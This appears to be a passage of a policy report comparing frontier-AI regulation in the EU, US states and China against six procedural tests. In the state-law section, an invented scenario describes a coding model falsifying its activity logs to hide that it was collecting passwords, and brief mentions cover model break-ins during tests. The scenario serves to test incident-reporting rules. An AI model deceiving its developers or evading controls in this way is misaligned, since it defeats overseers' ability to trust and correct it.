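The EU had a decent reason for the delay, set out in the amendment's opening paragraphs. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. The duties and enforcement date for frontier models did not change. The Commission published its proposal, companies and campaigners argued about it for months, and the Parliament and the Council had to agree. A lab following the debate could see the change coming and try to influence it, which Anthropic could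 not do on the afternoon of June 12. Still, a statute is less stable than it appears if legislators may rewrite it just before it applies.

### How the EU does on the six tests

The EU does best on *publication*. The Act, the procedure, the code and its drafts are all public, and a lab can use simple arithmetic to work out whether the strictest duties are likely to apply. The disputes over escaped models and serious incidents show the limits of publication, though both sides can at least read the text they disagree about.

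The Commission clearly has authority for ordinary enforcement against a model on sale in Europe. Its authority is doubtful for tests before release, and perhaps also for interim measures.

On *hearing and reasons*, a lab facing a fine gets written findings, the evidence behind them and time to answer. Interim measures are again the weak point, because the lab most needs a quick hearing then and the regulation does not spell one out.

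The Act has the only formal negotiation channel in the cases so far. Before ordering a corrective measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the lab. If the lab offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the lab breaks its commitments. Anthropic made commitments of this kind to Lutnick in June, but Lutnick's letter and his judgment set the terms for keeping them. A European lab would have a legal decision it could show to a court.

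*Independent review* is available for every binding decision. The Commission investigates, accuses and decides, so judges provide the first independent review, which may come years after a lab has lost its market.

The Act's record on *equal and lasting application* is mixed. The same threshold applies to American, Chinese and European labs, and open models above it must also meet the safety duties, whereas the American framework excludes open models. But the Commission did not name the labs it chose to question first, and it chose them partly by how much they had already talked to officials. The Digital Omnibus did not change the model duties, but labs now know that a deadline in the Act can move.

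## State laws in the United States and the federal attempt to override them

American labs have some published rules to follow, which state legislatures wrote. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York finished amending its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 that July. All three laws make labs disclose how they manage the worst risks and report serious incidents, but none lets an official block or recall a model. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has been trying to get state AI laws struck down or replaced.

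### What the three laws require

The table compares the final texts, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In these laws, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A *large* frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

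| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| What they must publish | A report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | The same | The same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report |
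| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it happened |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
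| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office can fine labs that fail to register | Attorney general; the agency can fine labs that fail to register |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

The threshold is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk, and Meta's Llama 3.1 falls between the two. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total, so a lab can cross the threshold well after a model's first training run.

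The most important document is the safety framework, which the lab writes itself. It must describe how the lab decides that a model has become dangerous and what the lab will do about it, but none of the three laws sets a threshold for danger. Once a lab publishes its framework, the attorney general can sue the lab for breaking it, which makes the lab's promises enforceable, unlike those in the White House accord. This also encourages labs to promise little and write vaguely, since it is harder to prove that a lab has broken a vague promise. A lab can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

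The penalties are small compared with the EU's. A first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million, whatever the lab's sales. The main penalty clauses also mention only large developers, so a startup with a very powerful model and little revenue seems to face no such fine for ignoring its duties.

### How labs bargained over the texts

California's first attempt failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which the legislature had passed in August 2024. The bill aimed to stop the largest models from causing "critical harms" such as major cyberattacks, and would have imposed a form of liability on developers. It would also have required labs to have a way to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill, according to Gluck (2024), in *California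 Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made several, told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

Governor Newsom objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then enlisted outside experts, whose working group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final version in June, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took a "trust but verify" approach. Its recommendations included transparency, reports of harmful events, and thresholds that adapt as the technology changes, according to the National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines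 Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, amended his new bill, SB 53, in July to incorporate the experts' findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 still uses computing power to determine which models it covers, the kind of threshold Newsom had questioned. But the threshold matters less in a law about disclosure, and a state department must recommend each year whether to update it.

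CalMatters' *SB 53* sets out how the bill changed between drafts. An early version required outside audits from 2030, but a later one dropped them. Legislators also redirected incident reports from the attorney general, who can sue labs, to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a lab as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea, under which the state may accept a federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as California's.

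In New York, industry won its largest concessions after the legislature had voted. The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After lobbying by the tech industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling it back. In December, she agreed to sign the original if lawmakers made her changes the next year (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. It also moved oversight from the attorney general to a new financial services office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment based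 the definition of a large developer on revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic praised the New York law when Hochul signed it, and asked for a federal one. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major personal donor to a political fund that was trying to keep Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind the law, out of Congress. So a lab's public position does not fully show what its leaders are working for.

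OpenAI's position shifted most visibly in Illinois. It first backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met those conditions by agreeing to EU requirements or signing an agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). OpenAI had raised the same idea in California. Anthropic backed a rival bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, including harms to children, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026 OpenAI told the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" and that people had misread its silence on that provision. Both labs then endorsed the stronger SB 315, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill*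 (2026).

SB 315 requires the outside audit that the other two states considered and dropped. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes New York's decision to drop the audit partly to heavy influence from industry, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the lobbying against the Illinois law. The X Radio reported that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a safety group and the state's emergency agency about who could be an auditor and how to protect company secrets. The lab chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the lab complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, not whether its models are safe.

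### Washington's attempt to override the states

Congress can override state laws by statute, a power called preemption, but it has been reluctant to do so for AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then acted without Congress in December. The table lists the main federal actions since then, mostly following Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

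| Move | What it does | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 11, 2025 | Creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withholds some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones | Displaces no state law by itself |
| Justice Department suit over Colorado's AI Act | Challenged a 2024 law on automated decisions such as hiring | Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court ruled |
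| White House legislative framework, March 20, 2026 | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A recommendation |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement, July 1, 2026 | Argues that federal law already displaces laws like Colorado's where they conflict | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Would bar states from adding certain duties for AI developers | Pending, with a rewrite under way |

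The executive order cannot displace a state law because the Constitution's supremacy clause gives priority only to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor a statute gave him that power. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation, but only using power that Congress gave them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC has no such power here. The FTC has proposed only a policy statement, which is guidance rather than a regulation.

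The president can still order his lawyers to sue, and a court can strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. The argument that state AI laws burden interstate commerce looks weak after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although out-of-state farmers would bear most of the cost. A First Amendment claim may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A lab could argue that a compulsory safety framework similarly forces it to speak on a disputed subject. The state would reply that it is requiring a business to disclose facts about its own product, which courts allow more readily.

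The FTC's theory seems to matter less for frontier labs. It builds on the order's claim that a state forces companies to deceive if it makes them alter a model's truthful answers. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 regulate what companies disclose and don't require them to change a model's answers.

A lawsuit can lead a state to change its law even if the case is weak. Colorado's governor signed a replacement law based on notices to consumers while suits by the Justice Department and xAI were pending. EPIC complained that the new law removed important testing requirements. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change, since Colorado had already struggled to make the original law workable. But another legislature facing a lawsuit and the loss of broadband money might reasonably soften its law before a court rules on whether it must.

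### Ceiling or floor?

A bill in Congress could settle the matter, depending on the kind of preemption it contains. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft on June 4 that would have preempted state laws for three years. The draft covered state laws on AI development and would have required audits of the leading labs twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.

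Their later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three frontier laws. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors and control over their own purchasing. On November 19, however, Trahan called for "floor preemption," under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force.

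A floor would give labs less certainty than they might expect from a national law, because Illinois could keep its audits and another state could add a stricter duty the following year. Someone would also have to decide which of two laws is more protective. If a federal law required reports of many kinds of incidents within 15 days, and a state law required reports of only a few kinds within 72 hours, either could be considered stricter. A ceiling, which also displaces stronger state laws, would be much more predictable, but if Congress set it low, states could not respond when it proved inadequate.

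Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. This makes a federal floor, which would leave stronger state laws in place, more likely than it was in June, though Trump could veto such a bill. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms.

### One incident in three states

Companies mainly complain that they cannot follow fifty different state laws at once. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork," and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the New York law "another unique state standard." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, finds that the three laws share a core template. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party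 Oversight*, OpenAI regards that template as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism."

An invented case can test both views. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, engineers at a large lab find that a model doing routine coding has falsified its activity logs to hide that it was collecting passwords to the lab's security systems. Nobody was testing it for deception. All three laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same words, and one of the four types is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the engineers conclude that this happened, the lab must report it everywhere:

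- by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, to the New York office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois attorney general;
- by Tuesday, March 16, to California's Office of Emergency Services.

For incident reporting, the patchwork of state laws is mostly an inconvenience. The lab could send all four offices the same page on Thursday, because the states require the same facts: the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. New York's deadline runs from either a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Waiting for the later date would gain the lab nothing, because the Illinois deadline runs from reasonable belief anyway. Missing all three states' deadlines would cost at most $3 million if these were first violations.

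The complaint is stronger on other points. Only Illinois requires audits, and New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers must renew their registration every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The three states' attorneys general, and then their courts, could also interpret "materially increased catastrophic risk" differently. The states tried to limit the problem by letting labs follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead. But Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also includes audits, so it might reject federal guidance that California accepts.

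The laws are also similar in what they do not require labs to report. Anthropic's break-ins of 2026 probably fall outside all three definitions, because they happened during tests, nobody was hurt, and the company found no attempt at concealment. The false homicide tip and the visa applications do not seem to be covered either. According to Mondaq, New York's original law defined a safety incident more broadly, and included a model acting without a user's request if this suggested that it could cause critical harm. That law was due to take effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it might well have required reports about the July break-ins. The amendment that brought New York's law closer to California's narrowed the definition and delayed the start to 2027, so some of the convergence that labs welcome came from requiring less of them.

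### Enforcement in the first year

Only California's frontier law was in force during 2026, and outsiders learn little from its reporting system because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first anonymized summary on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

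The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with a high hacking risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, but the dispute shows how a case might go, with the lab's lawyers arguing over a document that the lab wrote and could revise.

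### How the state laws do on the six tests

States have general power to legislate for public safety, so their authority is not in serious doubt unless a court or Congress says otherwise. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a lab's contract with a federal agency. The contract exception could matter if the Pentagon wrote secrecy terms that conflicted with the state's disclosure requirements.

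The laws are public, so a lab can read them, work out whether it is covered, and in New York and Illinois prepare for months before they apply. Deciding what counts as an incident still takes judgment, and no court has interpreted the definition yet.

Under these laws, an attorney general must sue to obtain the main penalties. The lab therefore gets a hearing and independent review at the same time, because it answers the case against it before a judge who does not work for the attorney general. In the European Union, the Commission decides first and the lab appeals afterward. New York and Illinois officials can themselves impose smaller fines of $1,000 a day for registration failures, but only after notice and a hearing.

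Each state law names an office that labs deal with. In New York, a lab can arrange its own schedule with that office for sending summaries of the risks of models it uses internally. But none of the three laws requires a public record of what an office has agreed to. The legislative bargaining is better documented because anyone can compare the drafts, though Hochul's deal with lawmakers was less open than the votes before and after it.

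The same thresholds apply to every lab, including developers of open models, whom the federal review framework leaves out. The laws' future is much less certain. New York rewrote its statute before it took effect. A lab preparing for January 2027 also has to budget for Illinois audits in 2028, which a federal law might cancel, preserve or duplicate before they begin.

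## China: registration, published standards and official discretion

Chinese officials can keep a model off the market, which none of the American state laws allows, although the regulation they rely on mentions only an assessment and a filing. The system is run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, which is both a state agency and an organ of the Communist Party. The law professor Zhang (2024) points out in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the CAC's predecessor belonged to the Party's propaganda department. That history helps explain why the rules mostly concern the content that models generate.

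### How a chatbot reaches the public

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese equivalent of the 2026 American break-ins would probably fall outside them if the lab had not yet released the model. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the CAC. In practice, these requirements cover nearly every public chatbot.

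The measures don't explain how the filing works. The best outside account comes from the pseudonymous Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 about filings they had handled. The usual steps were these:

1. The lab files its algorithm in an online registry, which is mostly a formality.
2. It makes a second, harder filing for the generative model. This includes the lab's own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
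3. It gives the CAC's provincial office accounts for testing the model before release.
4. If the officials are not satisfied, the lab adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name.

Some of the lawyers said that the provincial offices test models themselves, while others said that the offices only pass documents to Beijing. Practice may differ by province. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, the central CAC gives final approval.

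The CAC introduced the registry in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a user. Companies could file up to ten working days after launch. The 2023 measures refer to those rules, but officials now test generative models before launch. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model have an easier process and only register with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of November 20, reported 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of October 31. The totals at the end of June were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The agency accepted 257 filings in those four months, about two a day. One company can file several services, so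 the number of labs is smaller.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Zhang reported that by late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. But Bit Wise quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan for labs with their own chatbots. Zhang's description fits the easier route for apps fairly well, so Zhang and Sheehan may partly have been describing different companies.

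### Thirty-one risks and a 90 percent pass mark

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the technical standard for these services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since November 1, 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups and is more specific than anything an American or European lab has to work with.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
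|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

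A lab writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the lab chooses how to distribute the rest. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions for a test judged by hand and at least 1,000 for a test judged by software. In each test, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. If everyone agrees on what is acceptable, samples this large mean that a model that answers 92 percent of the bank acceptably will almost always pass and one at 88 percent will almost always fail.

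The standard includes a second test to prevent labs from passing by making their models refuse anything political. The lab writes at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs," among other subjects. A lab therefore has to train its model to discuss Chinese politics in an approved way, which is harder than training it to refuse.

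A lab also may not train on a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy," and the lab needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords for filtering.

No category in the list deals specifically with hacking, biological weapons or loss of human control, the risks that most worry Western regulators of frontier models. Some dangerous answers would count as endangering national security, and labs must check their models for hidden backdoors. But the test measures how often a model gives a bad answer, not how much damage its worst answer could do, so a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos could probably pass.

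The standard is officially a recommended one, and its test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference." But its introduction presents it as support for filing and testing, so a lab that wants the CAC to accept its model would be unwise to ignore it. Georgetown University's editors of the English translation doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese labs compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

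### The test that officials keep to themselves

Officials also run their own test, whose contents they have not published, so passing the published test does not guarantee acceptance. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that local officials were asking models about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, and were also reviewing training data and safety processes, according to NBC Chicago's summary. According to Euronews (2024), one company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and had passed later after some guessing.

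Bit Wise's lawyers said much the same. One of them explained that a lab cannot formally fail because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some labs might repeat this process for a long time. What happened to one company might not happen to another, or to the same company three months later. Officials also seem to stay in touch with a lab after launch, as they do with social media platforms.

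Keeping the questions secret makes sense, as it does for the American hacking benchmark, but that doesn't explain why officials would withhold the category in which a model failed. Still, a Chinese lab knows the risks and the pass marks in advance, whereas the White House kept even the outline of its review framework from the public.

All this evidence dates from before the 2025 standard took effect, and the process may have become clearer since. Outsiders cannot check whether it has, because the CAC publishes only accepted filings, not the number of attempts or the waiting time. In May 2024 a Chinese news site estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many labs were stuck.

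### Who writes the rules, and what changed in 2023

The CAC published a draft of the interim measures on April 11, 2023, and asked for public comments. It issued the final version jointly with six other agencies on July 10. Zhang compares the two texts.

| Subject | April draft | July final |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Accuracy of answers | Providers must ensure that content is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
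| Illegal answers | Retrain the model within three months | Retrain the model, with no deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | A warning or limits on functions may be enough |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban dropped |

The change on accuracy mattered most. No lab can guarantee that a language model's answers are true, so the draft required the impossible, which is one of the failures of Fuller's King Rex. Zhang reads the revisions as a victory for the ministries that promote industry and science over a regulator concerned with control. She quotes a Chinese legal scholar who called the failure to develop AI the biggest threat to national security.

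Companies had a more direct role in writing the technical standard. It lists about forty drafting organizations, including the labs DeepSeek and MiniMax, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, several leading universities and a research institute of the police ministry. The standards committee, National Technical Committee 260, published a preliminary draft in October 2023. Its February 2024 version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, added a security check of the hardware and software a model depends on. The central government released a draft national standard under the same title for feedback in May 2024 and issued the final text in April 2025, with more detail on copyright and personal data.

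The standard became more demanding in places even though the labs took part in drafting it, which is slight evidence against regulatory capture. But the list of drafters does not show what any company asked for, and a large lab may welcome detailed requirements that a smaller rival will struggle to meet.

### Sudden crackdowns or steady rule-making

Zhang is better known for describing a less orderly process, in which regulation repeatedly loosens and tightens. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, a Project Syndicate interview about her book *High Wire*, she says that Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they are lenient with an industry while the leadership wants growth. Bad news reaches the leaders slowly, and the problem is serious by the time they react. Every agency then rushes to show its loyalty by cracking down.

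Her main example is the campaign against technology companies from 2020 to 2022. On November 2, 2020, four financial regulators published draft rules on small online loans. The next day, the payments company Ant Group had to suspend the largest share offering in history. Antitrust guidelines followed about a week later, and regulators of banking, data and education joined in. The campaign cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. Zhang thinks lenient AI rules today could lead to a similar crisis later.

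Sheehan (2023) gives more weight to the rules themselves, describing China's AI regulations as among the earliest and most detailed in the world. Zhang cites his argument that the United States could learn from a targeted, iterative approach. The filing duty supports his account, since Chinese regulators applied it first to recommendation algorithms, then to deepfakes and then to chatbots.

Much of what happened to Chinese labs in 2025 and 2026 looks like this steady regulation. The new standard came out months before it took effect. On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions that form emotional bonds with users, according to a University of Cologne blog. That autumn, the CAC's list of 133 new filings included one such service. Foreign companies use the system too. In November, Apple extended its Apple Intelligence filing to tablets and laptops, according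 to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion. Chinese authorities began a review almost at once, and in March 2026 they barred two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its statement was one line long, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026), and cited "laws and regulations" without elaborating. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) called the decision a surprise that was likely to chill the AI sector.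 When the order came, the sale had closed and Meta had already integrated the business, according to the law firm O'Melveny (2026).

In September the CAC was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). Anthropic had accused Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers. A lab collects such answers by sending Claude large numbers of questions, and any data in those questions reaches Anthropic. Alibaba was not the focus of the inquiry, although its campaign to collect Claude's answers was reportedly larger.

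Both interventions concerned a company, its founders or its data leaving China, and had little to do with a model's output. A Chinese lab can therefore follow a fairly stable routine to launch a chatbot and still face a sudden order if it sells itself to a foreign buyer. This fits a saying among Chinese lawyers, cited by Zhang, that "small cases are adjudicated by law, while major cases are decided by politics."

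Zhang's prediction of a crackdown on AI remains untested. Three fairly calm years fit Sheehan's account, but they also fit the lenient phase of Zhang's cycle. The better test will come after a Chinese model causes serious, visible harm. Another filing requirement from the CAC would support Sheehan's account, while a rush of penalties from a dozen agencies would support Zhang's.

### China and the six tests

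The interim measures clearly give officials authority to inspect a service, order corrections, and suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious. Their authority to block a launch is less certain, because China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create a licensing requirement through their own rules, and the interim measures are such rules. This may be why the process is called a filing.

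Publishing the standard is a strength of China's system, because a start-up that has never met a regulator can read it and run most of the tests itself. A major gap is that officials do not publish the test they run themselves.

A lab gets repeated chances to fix its model, which helps it more than a single hearing would, but it may have to guess the reasons for a refusal. The planning agency gave no public reasons for the Manus order.

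The provincial CAC office is a known *negotiation channel*, but nobody publishes the changes it asks for, so each lab has to learn about them from its lawyers or its own failed attempts. Labs also have good reason to keep quiet about their dealings with officials, because the same officials will judge their next model.

*Independent review* is the weakest point. Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, but Zhang writes that the courts lack independence, remain under close Party oversight and are expected to follow central policy. A lab suing the CAC would need such a court to overrule a body that is itself part of the Party. If officials keep asking for changes without issuing a decision, the lab may have nothing to challenge. Review of the Manus order is even more limited, because China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final.

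On *equal and lasting application*, the same 31 risks apply to small and large companies, but the lawyers' accounts suggest that officials treated companies differently and changed their approach from month to month. Zhang notes that the Chinese state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. That gives officials a reason to be lenient for now, and to favor some labs over others.

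## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table scores the seven cases on the six tests. "Yes" means officials largely met the test, "partly" means they met some of it or met it late, and "no" means they mostly failed it.

| Case | Authority | Publication | Hearing and reasons | Negotiation channel | Independent review | Equal and lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation | Partly: one court said no, another yes | Partly: public statutes, unexpected use | No: allegations came after the decision | Partly: real drafts, but superiors cut them short | Yes: two courts, slowly | No: two years of accepted terms became a threat |
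| June export order | Partly: a licensing power, but doubtful over mere access | No: a private letter | Partly: hurried calls before, proper talks after | Partly: improvised in the crisis | No: the order ended before a ruling | No: rivals' models could do the same |
| Voluntary review | Partly: officials may ask but not require | No: secret threshold and framework | Yes: a month of talks, though not with customers | Partly: at least five offices, no record | No: no formal decision to appeal | Partly: both top labs, but no open models |
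| Incident reporting demand | No: the task force cited no law | Partly: public text, key terms undefined | Partly: reasons, but no procedure for replying | Partly: known officials, no record | No: nothing to challenge until a penalty | Partly: every company, but a temporary task force |
| European Union | Yes, except perhaps over tests before release | Yes: law, code and drafts | Yes, except perhaps for interim measures | Yes: commitments can become binding | Yes: EU courts, slowly | Partly: same threshold, movable deadlines |
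| US state laws | Yes, unless federal law overrides them | Yes: public before they apply | Yes: before a judge | Partly: known offices, no public record | Yes: the state must sue for the main penalties | Partly: same thresholds, uncertain future |
| China | Partly: clear power to suspend, less clear to block a launch | Partly: public pass marks, secret official test | Partly: repeated tries, unclear reasons | Partly: a known office, no record | No: courts follow the Party | Partly: same standard, uneven treatment |

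The US federal government acted in the first four cases and clearly met a test in only 2 of 24 instances. The EU and the states did much better, and both started from legislation about AI models. No government fully met the test of equal and lasting application.

The scores are probably too generous to the EU and the states, because their laws have had little use. The Commission has not finished a case against a frontier lab, and no court has interpreted the state laws. The federal cases, by contrast, show officials in the middle of a dispute, when any procedure looks worse. Research on telephone regulators suggests that how laws work in practice matters. *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, a study of 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries by Trillas and Montoya, found that measures of a regulator's independence based on law alone could give a partly distorted picture.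 Independence in law and practice combined was associated with wider telephone networks.

Some scores are also open to argument. A reader who accepts the D.C. Circuit's ruling would give the Pentagon a yes on authority for the surviving designation, and one who thinks a hearing can come later in an emergency might give the June order a yes for the technical talks that followed it. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because the tests differ in importance. A lab that can go to court may be able to enforce the other five tests, while a lab that can't has to rely on its negotiator staying friendly.

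### Borrowed laws and overlapping offices

Officials in Washington mostly relied on laws that Congress had written for other problems, such as supplier sabotage or the spread of technology to foreign armies. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden official, told Axios that other countries had modernized their privacy, antitrust and transparency laws while the United States "didn't do any of it," which left it with a weak foundation for AI rules. He is partly right, but the EU has all of those laws and an AI statute too, and its officials still struggle to say how the statute treats an escaped model. The U.S. state laws cannot be used to stop a release, and China's published test has no category for hacking.

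When no statute names a regulator, any agency with a relevant power can claim the job. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the White House hastily set up a task force after the release of Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA, the agency that helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. Axios observed that companies without clear rules can end up dealing with personalities as much as policy.

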